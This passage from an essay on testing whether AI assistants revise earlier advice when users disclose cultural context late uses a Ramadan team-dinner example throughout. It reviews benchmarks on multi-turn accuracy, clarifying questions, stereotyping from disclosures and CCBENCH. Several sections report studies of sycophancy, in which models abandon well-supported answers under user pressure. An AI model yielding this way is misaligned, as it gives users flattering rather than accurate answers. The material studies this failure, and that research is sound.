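The first of these is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't make any model wait. The translation result is more informative for cultural tests. A dinner plan is more like a program than a translation, because one fact about sunset can change the whole timetable.

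The models' scores in good runs fell by only 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. If a benchmark ran each cultural conversation only once, its scores would therefore depend a fair amount on luck.

#### Results on 2026 models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show the same drop on most tasks. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks into a benchmark called Intent-Eval. Average accuracy across eight models was 91.7 percent when the whole task was in one message and 55.4 percent when it was split across several. The table gives both accuracies for four 2026 models and, for comparison, an old, small one.

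| Model | Code (%) | Database (%) | Tool calls (%) | Math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 | 97 → 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 → 25 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 | 76 → 34 |

Three of the four models now lose almost nothing on code, perhaps because developers have trained models heavily on long coding sessions. The database and tool-call results are odd, since three quite different models are within a point of each other on databases and the weakest model is the best at tool calls. The way the benchmark splits or scores these tasks may be lowering every model's results, so the 36-point average probably overstates how badly current models handle late information. Training can also help.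 For *Found in Conversation*, Chen and colleagues trained each of five models on its own single-message answers, and they consider the problem largely fixable.

Earlier answers may not cause most of the loss. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed 2,973 finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced all of each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average. If reliance on premature solutions were the main problem, deleting them should have raised scores far more. Some of the difficulty seems to come from combining facts scattered over several messages, which has nothing to do with defaults.

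### Whether early assumptions are mistakes

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object to treating early assumptions as errors. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies, so a model given an incomplete request reasonably infers what a typical user would want and offers a provisional answer. In their view, the failure comes later, when the user and the model misunderstand each other. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' benchmark never object to a wrong answer. They only supply the next fact, which the model may take as a sign that its answer so far was acceptable.

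To test this, Liu and colleagues put a second model, the *mediator*, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one clear request. It follows short rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. One rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. GPT-5.2 scored above 90 percent when it received the full instructions at once, 48.5 percent when they came in pieces, and 72.6 percent when the mediator rewrote the pieces. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2 also gained about 20 points with the mediator. A tool that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them later added only 3 points for GPT-4o mini, so forgetting wasn't the main problem.

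The objection is right about the first answer. Someone who asks for a dinner plan usually wants a plan, and a 6 pm start is a reasonable guess. The objection is less convincing about later answers. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model can't close the gap because the user has left out information that the model needs. But by the last message in this benchmark, the user has supplied all of it. The mediator recovered its 20 points from the same transcript that the assistant had, so the information was available. One of the mediator's generated rules is to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which fits Laban and colleagues' account rather well.

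### When the user supplies the missing fact

In a cultural test, the user supplies the missing fact and may do so in a message that contains nothing else. This should be easier for the model than collecting details from half a dozen messages, and it seems to be, though performance still drops somewhat.

Laban and colleagues tried ending the conversation with a message that restated every requirement. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, but it scored 90.9 percent when it received the same requirements as a list with no conversation before it. GPT-4o mini showed a similar gap, scoring 66.5 percent with the conversation and 84.4 percent without it.

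*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match because its design comes close to comparing adapting with revising. Each task starts with an ambiguous request. In one example, a user wants to polish a memo for a "review", the assistant writes for a board meeting, and the user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure. The researchers gave models the same information in two orders, with the clarification either before or after the ambiguous part. When the clarification came second, success fell from 50.0 to 42.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 55.4 to 45.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

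They also looked for traces of the abandoned interpretation in the final answer, such as a memo that still reads like a board paper. These traces were more common in code than in plans and prose. In the planning tasks, which most resemble the dinner, models acknowledged the clarification 96 percent of the time and changed their answer 93 percent of the time. But they succeeded at only 37.5 percent of planning tasks in the ambiguous-first order, so leftover assumptions can't explain most of the failures. The evidence also comes from only two ageing models, one of which served as the judge.

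Intent-Eval includes a version in which the user changes a requirement, for example from four bags to two. Accuracy was 5.55 points lower than in the version without a change. But two harmless clarifying messages alone lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so the change added only about one point to the drop. This is the easy case because the user names the exact requirement to replace, whereas the user who shares the dinner guest list doesn't say what to change in the toast.

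Models don't always correct a wrong answer, even when the user explicitly complains. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models on questions about videos and had the user say that an earlier answer was wrong and ask for a revision. Accuracy rose by 11.3 points for InternVL3.5-8B, 3 to 6 points for GPT-4.1, and 1 point for LLaVA-Video-7B. Hiding LLaVA-Video-7B's earlier replies from it raised its accuracy by 22 points.

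Part of the drop probably carries over to cases where a user reveals cultural context late, but much less than the headline figures suggest. The experiments closest to this found losses of roughly 5 to 18 points. None of them involved cultural content, and nearly all used questions with answers that a program or simple answer key can check, unlike requests for dinner advice.

### Finding the assumption to repair

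When new context shows that an assistant's plan is wrong, the assistant has to determine how much of it to discard. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, telling the model to drop its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5 to 27.5 percent and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation. The trial was small, and starting again can also discard details worth keeping, such as the size of the group in the dinner plan.

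Li and colleagues found that the damage from splitting an instruction is often local to particular replies. They took 237 conversations in which splitting had hurt the result and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements changed nothing. Trying several replacements makes a chance improvement more likely, but a check on one of the models found gains beyond those from rerunning the conversation.

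Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, went further and built a system, Loci, that estimates which earlier interpretation is at fault. Suppose a user wants a flight no earlier than 6 pm and the assistant records "before 6 pm". Every flight it now proposes will be wrong, and a rejection doesn't reveal why. Loci considers each thing the user might want and gives every recorded interpretation $i$ a score

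$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

Here $b(x)$ is the probability, after the rejection, that the user wants $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the interpretation allows $x$ and 0 if it rules $x$ out. The score is the probability that the interpretation rules out what the user wants. Loci deletes interpretations with high scores, asks the user about those with middling scores, and keeps the rest.

The researchers tested Loci on guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B asked questions in its own words and sometimes misread the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed another 8 interactions on average to reach the right answer, while starting over took about 42. Llama was poor at finding its own mistakes. When the user confirmed or rejected each suspected mistake, choosing what to check with Loci took 41 percent fewer interactions than choosing with Llama. In dialogues about bookings, Loci's advantage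 was much smaller, at 2.6 interactions against 3.2 for starting over, and deleting every suspected mistake without asking took even fewer. In these dialogues, the assistant could recover a lost detail with one simple question.

For the dinner, this favours a targeted repair in which the assistant withdraws the wine for the fasting guests, asks for the city and date, and keeps the head count. But Loci can't be applied directly, since it needs a finite list of things the user might want and a user who rejects a proposal. It also looks for misreadings of what the user said, whereas a default fills in something the user didn't say. The assumption that the guests drink alcohol is on record only if the assistant wrote it down, which is another reason to state guesses. Lin and colleagues found that listing assumptions before answering cut wrong commitments from 40 to 27 percent, and that asking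 first cut them to zero.

### When the first answer should lose points

A test of revision should not penalise the first answer for making a reasonable assumption. The user left the details out, and a provisional plan is often more useful than a list of questions. Penalising the assumption would reward assistants that question every user. If the request gave no hint of the user's cultural context and the user can still change the plan, only the later turns should be scored.

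The first answer should lose points for faults the assistant could have avoided with the information it had, including factual errors and overlooked cues. If the opening request had mentioned iftar, suggesting a wine toast at six would have been a failure to adapt. Saying that every team follows the assistant's default is also a false claim, even if this team does. If the assistant can order the food or send the invitations itself, it should ask about diets first, because a disclosure in the next message would come too late.

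If an assistant asks about diets before it plans anything, testers can't tell whether it would have revised a default assumption. They should leave such conversations out of the revision score, since a zero would penalise good behaviour and full marks would credit an untested skill. They should also report how many they left out, because an assistant that asks in the hard cases and plans only in the easy ones could score higher than one that plans in every case, just because its plans were easier to revise.

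## Revision, clarification and accommodation

An assistant can respond acceptably to a disclosure in three ways, all of which earn credit in the test that Nejadgholi and colleagues proposed:

- *Revision* is changing or withdrawing earlier advice that conflicts with the disclosure.
- *Clarification* is asking a question whose answer would change the advice.
- *Accommodation* is fitting later advice to the disclosure without going back to the earlier advice.

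It can also fail in four ways. The table illustrates each with a short reply to the user who has just mentioned the fasting guests and the certificate that covers only chicken.

| Label | Reply | Conflicts left in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | "That changes the plan. Start at sunset, toast with something non-alcoholic, and serve the certified chicken instead of the steak." | None |
| Clarification | "Which city is the dinner in, and on what date? Six o'clock may be before sunset." | Wine, steak |
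| Accommodation | "I'd also ask the venue for a quiet room where guests can pray." | Time, wine, steak |
| No change | "Here's a draft invitation: join us at six for a toast and a steak dinner." | Time, wine, steak |
| Acknowledgement without change | "Thank you for telling me. Ramadan is a special time, and your colleagues will appreciate the invitation." | Time, wine, steak |
| Partial change | "I've replaced the steak with the certified chicken. The toast is still at six." | Time, wine |
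| Refusal or retreat into generalities | "Everyone observes Ramadan differently, so choose inclusive options and consult your guests." | Time, wine, steak |

Accommodation is enough only when nothing in the earlier plan still conflicts with what the user has disclosed. The prayer room is a good idea, but a reply that only adds one shouldn't pass, because it leaves the conflicts in the first plan unrepaired. It would pass if the first plan had already been to serve juice and chicken after dark, because there would be no conflict to repair.

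Real replies usually fit more than one of these labels, so testers should label the response to each conflict separately. A reply passes if, for each conflict, it either makes a revision or asks a necessary question. By that standard, the clarification in the table handles the start time but fails on the wine and the steak. This is strict, but one remaining conflict can spoil the evening, as when a toast is scheduled before sunset for guests who can't drink until then.

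The last reply in the table gives the user nothing to act on, although the assistant already has enough information to fix the wine and the steak. This distinguishes it from clarification, which it can resemble because it mentions consulting the guests.

### Whether the assistant must say it was wrong

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) defines *retraction* as immediately acknowledging that an answer is wrong or doesn't meet the user's requirements, whether or not a correct answer follows. An assistant can therefore retract a plan without revising it, for example by writing "You're right, that plan doesn't suit your guests" and stopping there. It can also send a new plan without acknowledging the problem with the old one, which is more useful to the user than a retraction alone.

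The assistant can correct a plan without comment if the new plan replaces all of the old one and the user hasn't acted on the old one yet. Otherwise it should point out what has changed. For example, if its reply about an event covers only the menu, the user can't tell whether the six o'clock start still holds. If the user has already sent the invitations, they could easily miss a changed start time in a new timetable.

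When the user mentions the fast, the assistant only needs to write "That changes the start time." Wine and steak were reasonable guesses when the user had given only the size of the group, so "I was wrong" would overstate the fault. But if the assistant had written that the fast ends at noon, it should correct that factual error explicitly, because the user may have believed it and repeated it to others.

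### Repair in NormGenesis

Some testers might also want the model to apologise. *NormGenesis* is the best source on how apologies fit into cultural repair, though its evidence is indirect. It contains 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, which GPT-4.1 wrote using expert-edited examples. In a third of them the speakers follow a social norm, and in another third someone breaks one. In the remaining 3,600, called *violation-to-resolution* dialogues, someone breaks a norm and the speakers then recognise and repair the damage.

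The table shows how often each repair strategy appears in these dialogues, and the most common order.

| | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology (%) | 98.7 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| Explanation (%) | 91.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Empathy (%) | 90.6 | 62.0 | 89.2 |
| Compensation (%) | 82.8 | 79.3 | 72.4 |
| Humour (%) | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Most common order | Explanation, apology, compensation (33%) | Apology, explanation, compensation (29%) | Empathy, apology, explanation (32%) |

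These figures describe how GPT-4.1 portrays speakers of each language, and real speakers may behave differently. Even so, no order accounts for more than a third of the dialogues in any language, which is a reason not to require a particular order in a rubric. Nearly all the dialogues contain an apology because someone has broken a norm, whereas an assistant that made a reasonable guess about a dinner has not broken one.

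The labels are more useful for testing revision. Every turn has a label for whether it follows the norm, another for the speaker's intention and emotion, and a justification. Testers could label a dinner conversation the same way, marking the turn that introduced the wine and the turn that withdrew it.

A score for a whole dialogue loses this information. When GPT-4o rated the dialogues from 1 to 5 for social appropriateness, the English ones averaged 4.98 if the speakers followed the norm, 3.24 if they broke and repaired it, and 1.19 if they only broke it. GPT-4o seems to have marked the repaired dialogues down for the original offence. Human raters, who saw only Korean and Chinese dialogues, rated the repaired ones almost as high as those that followed the norm (4.38 against 4.50 in Korean and 4.50 against 4.75 in Chinese). But the human averages may rest on very few ratings. The paper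 describes samples of 100 dialogues per type, yet every human average is a multiple of one eighth to two decimal places, which is unlikely with that many dialogues.

For the main result on repair, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on dialogues from NormGenesis, including repairs, and another on NormDial, an older collection without repairs. Each copy then continued 100 conversations that began with someone breaking a norm. In blind comparisons, people preferred the copy trained on NormGenesis 82 percent of the time.

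The researchers credit the repair dialogues, but NormGenesis and NormDial differ in other ways. In a separate automatic comparison, GPT-4o mini trained only on NormGenesis dialogues that follow norms also beat the version trained on NormDial, 65 percent of the time in English and 75 percent in Chinese. Training on NormGenesis without the repair dialogues would have isolated their effect, but the paper reports no such test on these 100 conversations.

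None of this, including the 82 percent result, tests whether an assistant adapts or revises its answers when a user discloses new context. The speakers repair offences against each other, such as spoiling the mood at a gathering, and no user reveals a fact that makes earlier advice wrong.

### When a question is necessary

After a user reveals new context, the assistant needs to ask a question if the answer would change the advice, the user hasn't already given it, and the assistant can't easily cover the possibilities without it. "Which city, and on what date?" meets all three conditions if the user needs a clock time for the invitation. "Do any of your guests have dietary requirements?" is unnecessary because the user has just listed them. "What would you like me to change?" is worse because it asks the user to work out the revisions after they have already supplied the facts.

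Asking whether the fasting guests will want wine gives the user unnecessary work, since the disclosure makes the answer fairly clear. But it is reasonable to ask whether the guests mind colleagues drinking beside them, because people differ on this and the user may know.

Often the assistant can answer and ask in the same message. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about documents, bases the ideal response to an underspecified question on how many meanings the question could have. If there are two or three, the model gives a short answer for each and asks which one applies. If there are four to eight, it lists them without answering and then asks. If there are more, it asks an open question. For the dinner, the assistant could let the user act without replying by writing, "If sunset is before six, keep the time. If it's later, start at sunset. Which city and date is it?"

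*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) names the two mistakes a model can make in deciding whether to ask for clarification: *under-clarifying*, which is answering when it should have asked, and *over-clarifying*, which is asking when it could have answered.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, also found that models rarely ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses took in different films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so in at most about 5 percent of responses to ambiguous questions.

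The recognition figures somewhat overstate how well the models recognize ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. The study looks at first answers, so it shows more about how default assumptions enter a conversation than about how models respond when a user reveals new context.

Models that do ask may stop too soon. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built puzzles in which a model had to request a known number of missing facts, and tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In logic puzzles with two facts missing, models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The dinner example also has two missing facts, because sunset depends on both the city and the date, so an assistant that asks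 only for the city still can't set the time.

Huang and colleagues scored whether a model had gathered enough information separately from whether its final answer was correct, because a model can guess correctly without asking. A model can also ask and still answer incorrectly. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on models trained to answer questions about finance, and concludes that improving how they use the user's reply matters at least as much as improving when they ask. Testers should therefore give an assistant only provisional credit for asking a question, and check in the next turn that it used the answer.

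*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated online medical consultations in which patients raise concerns and disclose details as the conversation goes on. Across 12 model families, models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Their replies were also longer, which left more room for errors, so the questions may not be the cause.

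Clarifying questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as planning a group dinner in Chicago with a budget, separate bills and a single table. Half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw a recommendation. Everyone received one sound recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. In a pilot study, only 6 of 21 people spotted such an error.

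Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including their errors. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The questions came before the only recommendation, so this result is about adapting. The recommendations also followed the preferences participants had just expressed, which may explain some of the satisfaction.

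If the effect also applies to disclosures, an assistant that asks for the city but leaves the wine in the plan could do more harm than one that asks no questions, because the user may stop checking the plan. User satisfaction would then be a poor measure of revision.

### When the user only objects

Suppose the user writes only, "I don't think this plan works," without mentioning a fast or a certificate. The assistant has learned that the user is unhappy but not why, so it should ask. If the user writes, "No wine, please," the assistant should drop the wine without asking for a reason, because the user is the host and the choice is a matter of taste. If the user writes, "Are you sure the fast ends at sunset?", the assistant should confirm that it does, because the user's doubt doesn't change the fact.

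A test of revision should reward changing an answer for a good reason, not just any change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggest judging a change by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. *Pander Score* (2026) applies a similar idea to *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to defer to users without good reason. It uses a model to judge whether a message adds evidence that is novel, credible and meaningful.

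When a user discloses cultural context, the assistant should usually accept it. The assistant can't check that a user's guests are fasting, but the user is in a good position to know and has little reason to invent it. A user's general claims deserve less weight. The assistant should accept a user's statement that their guests are happy with uncertified beef, but politely disagree if the user makes a false claim about certification itself, such as "A certificate for chicken always covers beef."

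#### How often models give way

Models change their answers less often when a user only expresses doubt than when the user proposes another answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4 to 11 percent of their answers, while asserting a false answer led them to change 15 to 34 percent. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of the user's disagreement from that of the proposed answer, and finds that the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions.

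Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured giving way and justified revision side by side. After a model had answered a factual or math question, the researchers either pressed it with a wrong answer or gave it a note with relevant evidence. They then calculated two rates:

$$R_{\text{yield}}=\frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{answers correct at first}}$$

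$$R_{\text{update}}=\frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{answers wrong at first}}$$

A good model has a low first rate and a high second one. The models were small and open, and the results are averages over four sets of questions:

| Model | Gave way to pressure (%) | Updated on a reference note (%) | Updated when the user claimed the same thing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
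| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The last column shows the results when "I think" was put in front of the evidence, which made every model less likely to correct itself. This could matter for cultural tests, where the new context always comes from the user. It probably matters less for the dinner than for trivia, because a model has no knowledge of its own about who is fasting. This experiment does test revision, because the model has already answered when it receives the evidence.

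Recent models still give in to user pressure over longer conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, against a simulated user who kept up the pressure for five messages. On average, the models abandoned a supported position under pressure in 33 percent of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because when the researchers chose between two versions of a scenario, they favoured one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

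No model in that study broke the separate rule about updating on new evidence, which at least 54 scenarios targeted. This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether models revise well after a disclosure. In the paper's example, a user who suspects a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose produces a verified confession. The confession supports what the user was already arguing, so a model that just agrees with the user passes as easily as one that weighs the evidence. The user planning the dinner isn't arguing for anything, and the assistant has to work out for itself that the toast must change.

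#### Why the two are hard to separate

Training a model to stand firm can also make it worse at revising. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, its rate of giving way on one set of fact-checking questions fell by 33 points, but its rate of updating also fell, by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once helped, though every model still had at least one set of questions on which resistance and updating didn't both improve.

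Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a position that conflicted with its own answer 21 percent of the time when the user endorsed that position, and 27 percent when a source described as trustworthy did. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78 and 98 percent. The suggested answer was correct in half of the questions, so Opus 5 was rejecting correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

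A test that scored only revision would favour Sonnet 5 here, and one that scored only resistance would favour Opus 5. Neither test would show which model would plan the better dinner. The model already had an answer to these multiple-choice questions, but learning that a guest is fasting doesn't contradict its existing knowledge. Opus 5 could therefore resist changing an answer about chemistry and still move the toast to accommodate the guest's fast.

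### When a disclosure conflicts with medical fact or safety

Some disclosures describe a practice that could hurt someone. Suppose the user adds that one of the fasting guests has diabetes and has stopped taking insulin for the month. The assistant should still plan the meal for sunset, since the fast itself is the guest's decision. It should also explain that stopping insulin without medical advice can be life-threatening, and urge the user to get the guest to speak to a doctor straight away. The assistant would fail if it treated stopping insulin as one more custom to work around, or if it lectured the user about whether people with diabetes ought to fast.

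The labels still apply, but to separate parts of the reply. The disclosure should change the timetable but not the medical advice. The same approach works for the Malaysian family's tea ceremony, where the assistant can help keep the ritual while finding a way to burn incense within the hotel's rules.

Pulipaka and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether models can be firm and considerate at once. They scored sycophancy separately from *calibrated validation*, which means acknowledging what the user has shared, representing it accurately, and leaving personal decisions to the user. With an ordinary prompt, the eight models failed in 26 to 64 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of them failed in no more than 5.5 percent of the validation scenarios. The eighth, Grok 4.6, was the least sycophantic but failed most often on validation.

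The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but its validation failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. The other seven models showed the same pattern. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, did much better. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4 to 8.2 percent, and all four models tested with this prompt failed on validation in at most 2 of 110 scenarios. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so the results show that the combination is possible, but not how well the prompt would work elsewhere.

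Acknowledging a disclosure therefore shouldn't count against an assistant. Saying "Thank you for telling me" is polite, and is a failure only when the assistant says it instead of revising its answer.

### Revising a picture of the user

Most of these studies examine a model's replies for revision. DyCAC, a system that Dai and colleagues published in August 2026, builds revision into the assistant, with one mechanism for facts and another for cultural style.

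The system stores the facts in its memory. After each message, the underlying model proposes *assert*, *revise* and *retract* operations and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system then carries out those above a threshold. For the dinner, it might assert that several guests are fasting, revise the assumption that they can eat at six, and retract the assumption that everyone drinks.

It probably would not do all this. The memory tracks what the other speaker believes, wants and intends, not the advice the assistant has given. The prompt also tells the model to flag a change of belief only when the user clearly contradicts an earlier intention. The user planning the dinner has shown that the assistant guessed wrong, without contradicting anything they said before.

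Cultural style works through national profiles. Each country or region has six scores from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, covering traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The system keeps several candidate profiles and gives profile $i$ a weight

$$q_i=\frac{\pi_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\ell_j}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the model's estimate of how plausible it is that the speaker comes from that country, and $\ell_i$ is its estimate of how naturally the latest message fits a speaker from there. Suppose two countries start with plausibilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the message fits them at 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.36, so the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the second country overtakes the first. The system averages the profiles using these weights, then blends in a direct estimate of the speaker's style.

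The resulting scores determine which instructions about tone the model receives. A high score for acceptance of hierarchy, for example, leads to an instruction to phrase demands as suggestions. Reweighting the profiles can thus change how an assistant words the dinner plan, but it isn't designed to remove wine from the plan.

To see whether revising the profiles helps, Dai and colleagues divided the conversations in SOTOPIA, the test of social skill, by how often the leading profile changed. About 70 percent were "high-shift", with more than two changes. In these, DyCAC raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.732 to 0.818, a gain of 0.086. In the rest, the score rose from 0.704 to 0.753, a gain of 0.049. (SOTOPIA's overall scores are on a different scale.)

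The researchers take this as further evidence that dynamic adaptation works. It is weak evidence, because a "shift" is a change in DyCAC's own estimate, which may not reflect a change in the speaker. Longer conversations also give the estimate more chances to change, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference between the gains. Removing the profiles lowered the overall score from 3.80 to 3.61, slightly more than removing the memory did, which is better evidence that the profiles have an effect.

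The more basic objection is that a national average is a poor guide to a person. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles capture broad national differences and miss subcultures. They try to reduce this problem by mixing profiles and telling the model to judge style from the conversation, not from demographics. On CEDAR, a test of how emotions vary by culture, mixing profiles scores 0.5 to 2.6 points higher than using only the top profile.

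A problem remains in DyCAC's own example, where two characters negotiate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. When one character starts by talking about who will go free, DyCAC leans towards individualist profiles such as that of the United States, then shifts towards collectivist ones as the talk turns to cooperation. But the speaker may simply have changed tactics, as people of any nationality do in a negotiation.

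In the dinner example, the profiles cannot record a fast or a halal certificate. The user's disclosure could only shift the weights towards countries where many people observe Ramadan, and the typical attitude to hierarchy in those countries does not affect when these guests can eat.

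## Overgeneralising from what the user disclosed

An assistant that takes a disclosure seriously can still *overgeneralise* from it. This means inferring more about the user than the disclosure supports, usually from a stereotype of the user's group.

Suppose the user who asked for the team dinner is also one of the guests. After the assistant proposes wine and steak at six, the user writes, "The dinner is during Ramadan. I'm Muslim, but I don't fast." So the user can eat at six. An assistant that moves the meal to sunset for the user's sake has applied a rule about Muslims to someone who just said it doesn't apply to them.

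The opposite mistake is to decide that the user isn't observant and leave the wine and steak as they are. People skip the fast for many reasons, including illness, pregnancy and travel, and someone who doesn't fast may still avoid alcohol and eat only halal meat. The assistant could ask about both, or just add a halal main course and a soft drink, because many Muslims would want them and adding them does little harm if this user doesn't. Saying "Since you don't drink, I've removed the wine" is worse because it presents a guess as a fact.

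*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) sorts claims about a user into four kinds, which help to separate justified inference from overgeneralisation. The examples here are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Example for the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | "You aren't fasting, so six o'clock works for you." |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | "You may want a halal main course." |
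| Stereotype | Replaces evidence about the person with an assumption about the group | "You'll need to leave early for prayers." |
| Fabricated | Has no basis | "You prefer small restaurants." |

They count the first two as acceptable. To measure how often models go beyond these, they gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users and set six personal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then labelled about 144,000 claims in the replies. The share of claims that went too far ranged from 35 to 49 percent across the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, 10.5 percent of claims were stereotypes and 31.1 percent were fabricated.

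Some tasks can't be done without inventing details, which inflates these figures. When models had to describe the user's home, 57.8 percent of claims overgeneralised, compared with 27 percent when they chose a birthday present. The models did far better when asked outright to list what they could infer and give their evidence. The judge then rejected at most 4.6 percent of any model's inferences.

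Only a small pilot in this study concerns revision. The models kept a profile of each of two users over eight rounds of conversation, and Sun and colleagues never saw a model withdraw an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 still recorded one user as an urban professional after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. However, the prompt told the models to retain earlier entries, so this is weak evidence about how they behave without that instruction.

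### How a test can reward stereotyping

A benchmark might contain 100 conversations in which a Muslim user plans a dinner during Ramadan. If all 100 users fast and the judge checks whether the revised dinner starts after sunset, an assistant that moves the meal whenever the word "Muslim" appears scores 100 percent, the same as one that responds to what each user says. If 30 of the users say they don't fast and the judge checks each plan against what the user said, the first assistant drops to 70 percent and the second stays at 100.

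Rewarding visible signs of adaptation, such as a mention of iftar, makes overgeneralising worse. For the user who doesn't fast, the start time already in the plan is right, so a judge looking for a change would give the better reply a lower score.

### Users who follow some norms and avoid others

*CCBENCH*, released in July 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, deals with this by varying how far users follow their own culture's norms. It has 60 simulated users, or *personas*, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The researchers built the test in five steps:

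1. They took norms, and the values behind them, from health profiles by Mosaica, a reference source on cultures and religions.
2. They decided at random whether each persona holds each value.
3. GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations between each persona and an assistant. Three concern health or lifestyle, and the rest start from real chatbot queries. A filter removed statements such as "I am from" a named country but kept cues such as eating halal food.
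4. The model under test answered 52 questions from real health forums for each persona, which makes 3,120 pairs of persona and question.
5. For every norm that the persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how the answer should take account of it. GPT-5.2 then checked each answer against this list.

All the cues come before the only scored answer, so the benchmark tests adapting rather than revising.

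A persona's stance on a norm comes from the values linked to it. If $V_N$ is the set of values behind norm $N$, and $a(v)$ is 1 when the persona holds value $v$ and −1 when it doesn't, the stance depends on

$$\mu(N)=\frac{1}{|V_N|}\sum_{v\in V_N}a(v)$$

The persona follows the norm if $\mu$ is positive, avoids it if $\mu$ is negative, and is neutral if $\mu$ is zero. Neutral norms don't count towards the score.

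This gives more variety than treating all Afghans alike, but it still links some practices. The Afghan norms for halal food and for fasting in Ramadan both depend on the same value, religious adherence. An Afghan persona therefore follows both or neither, so the benchmark can't include the dinner guest who eats halal but doesn't fast.

#### The measures and the results

The *follow rate* is the share of recommendations that answers satisfy for norms the persona follows. The *avoid rate* is the same share for norms the persona avoids. The main score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low:

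$$S=\frac{2FA}{F+A}$$

With the earlier conversations in view, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5 percent and an avoid rate of 51.7 percent, so

$$S=\frac{2\times0.065\times0.517}{0.065+0.517}\approx0.115$$

An ordinary average would have been 0.29, which would hide how rarely the model accommodated norms that people follow.

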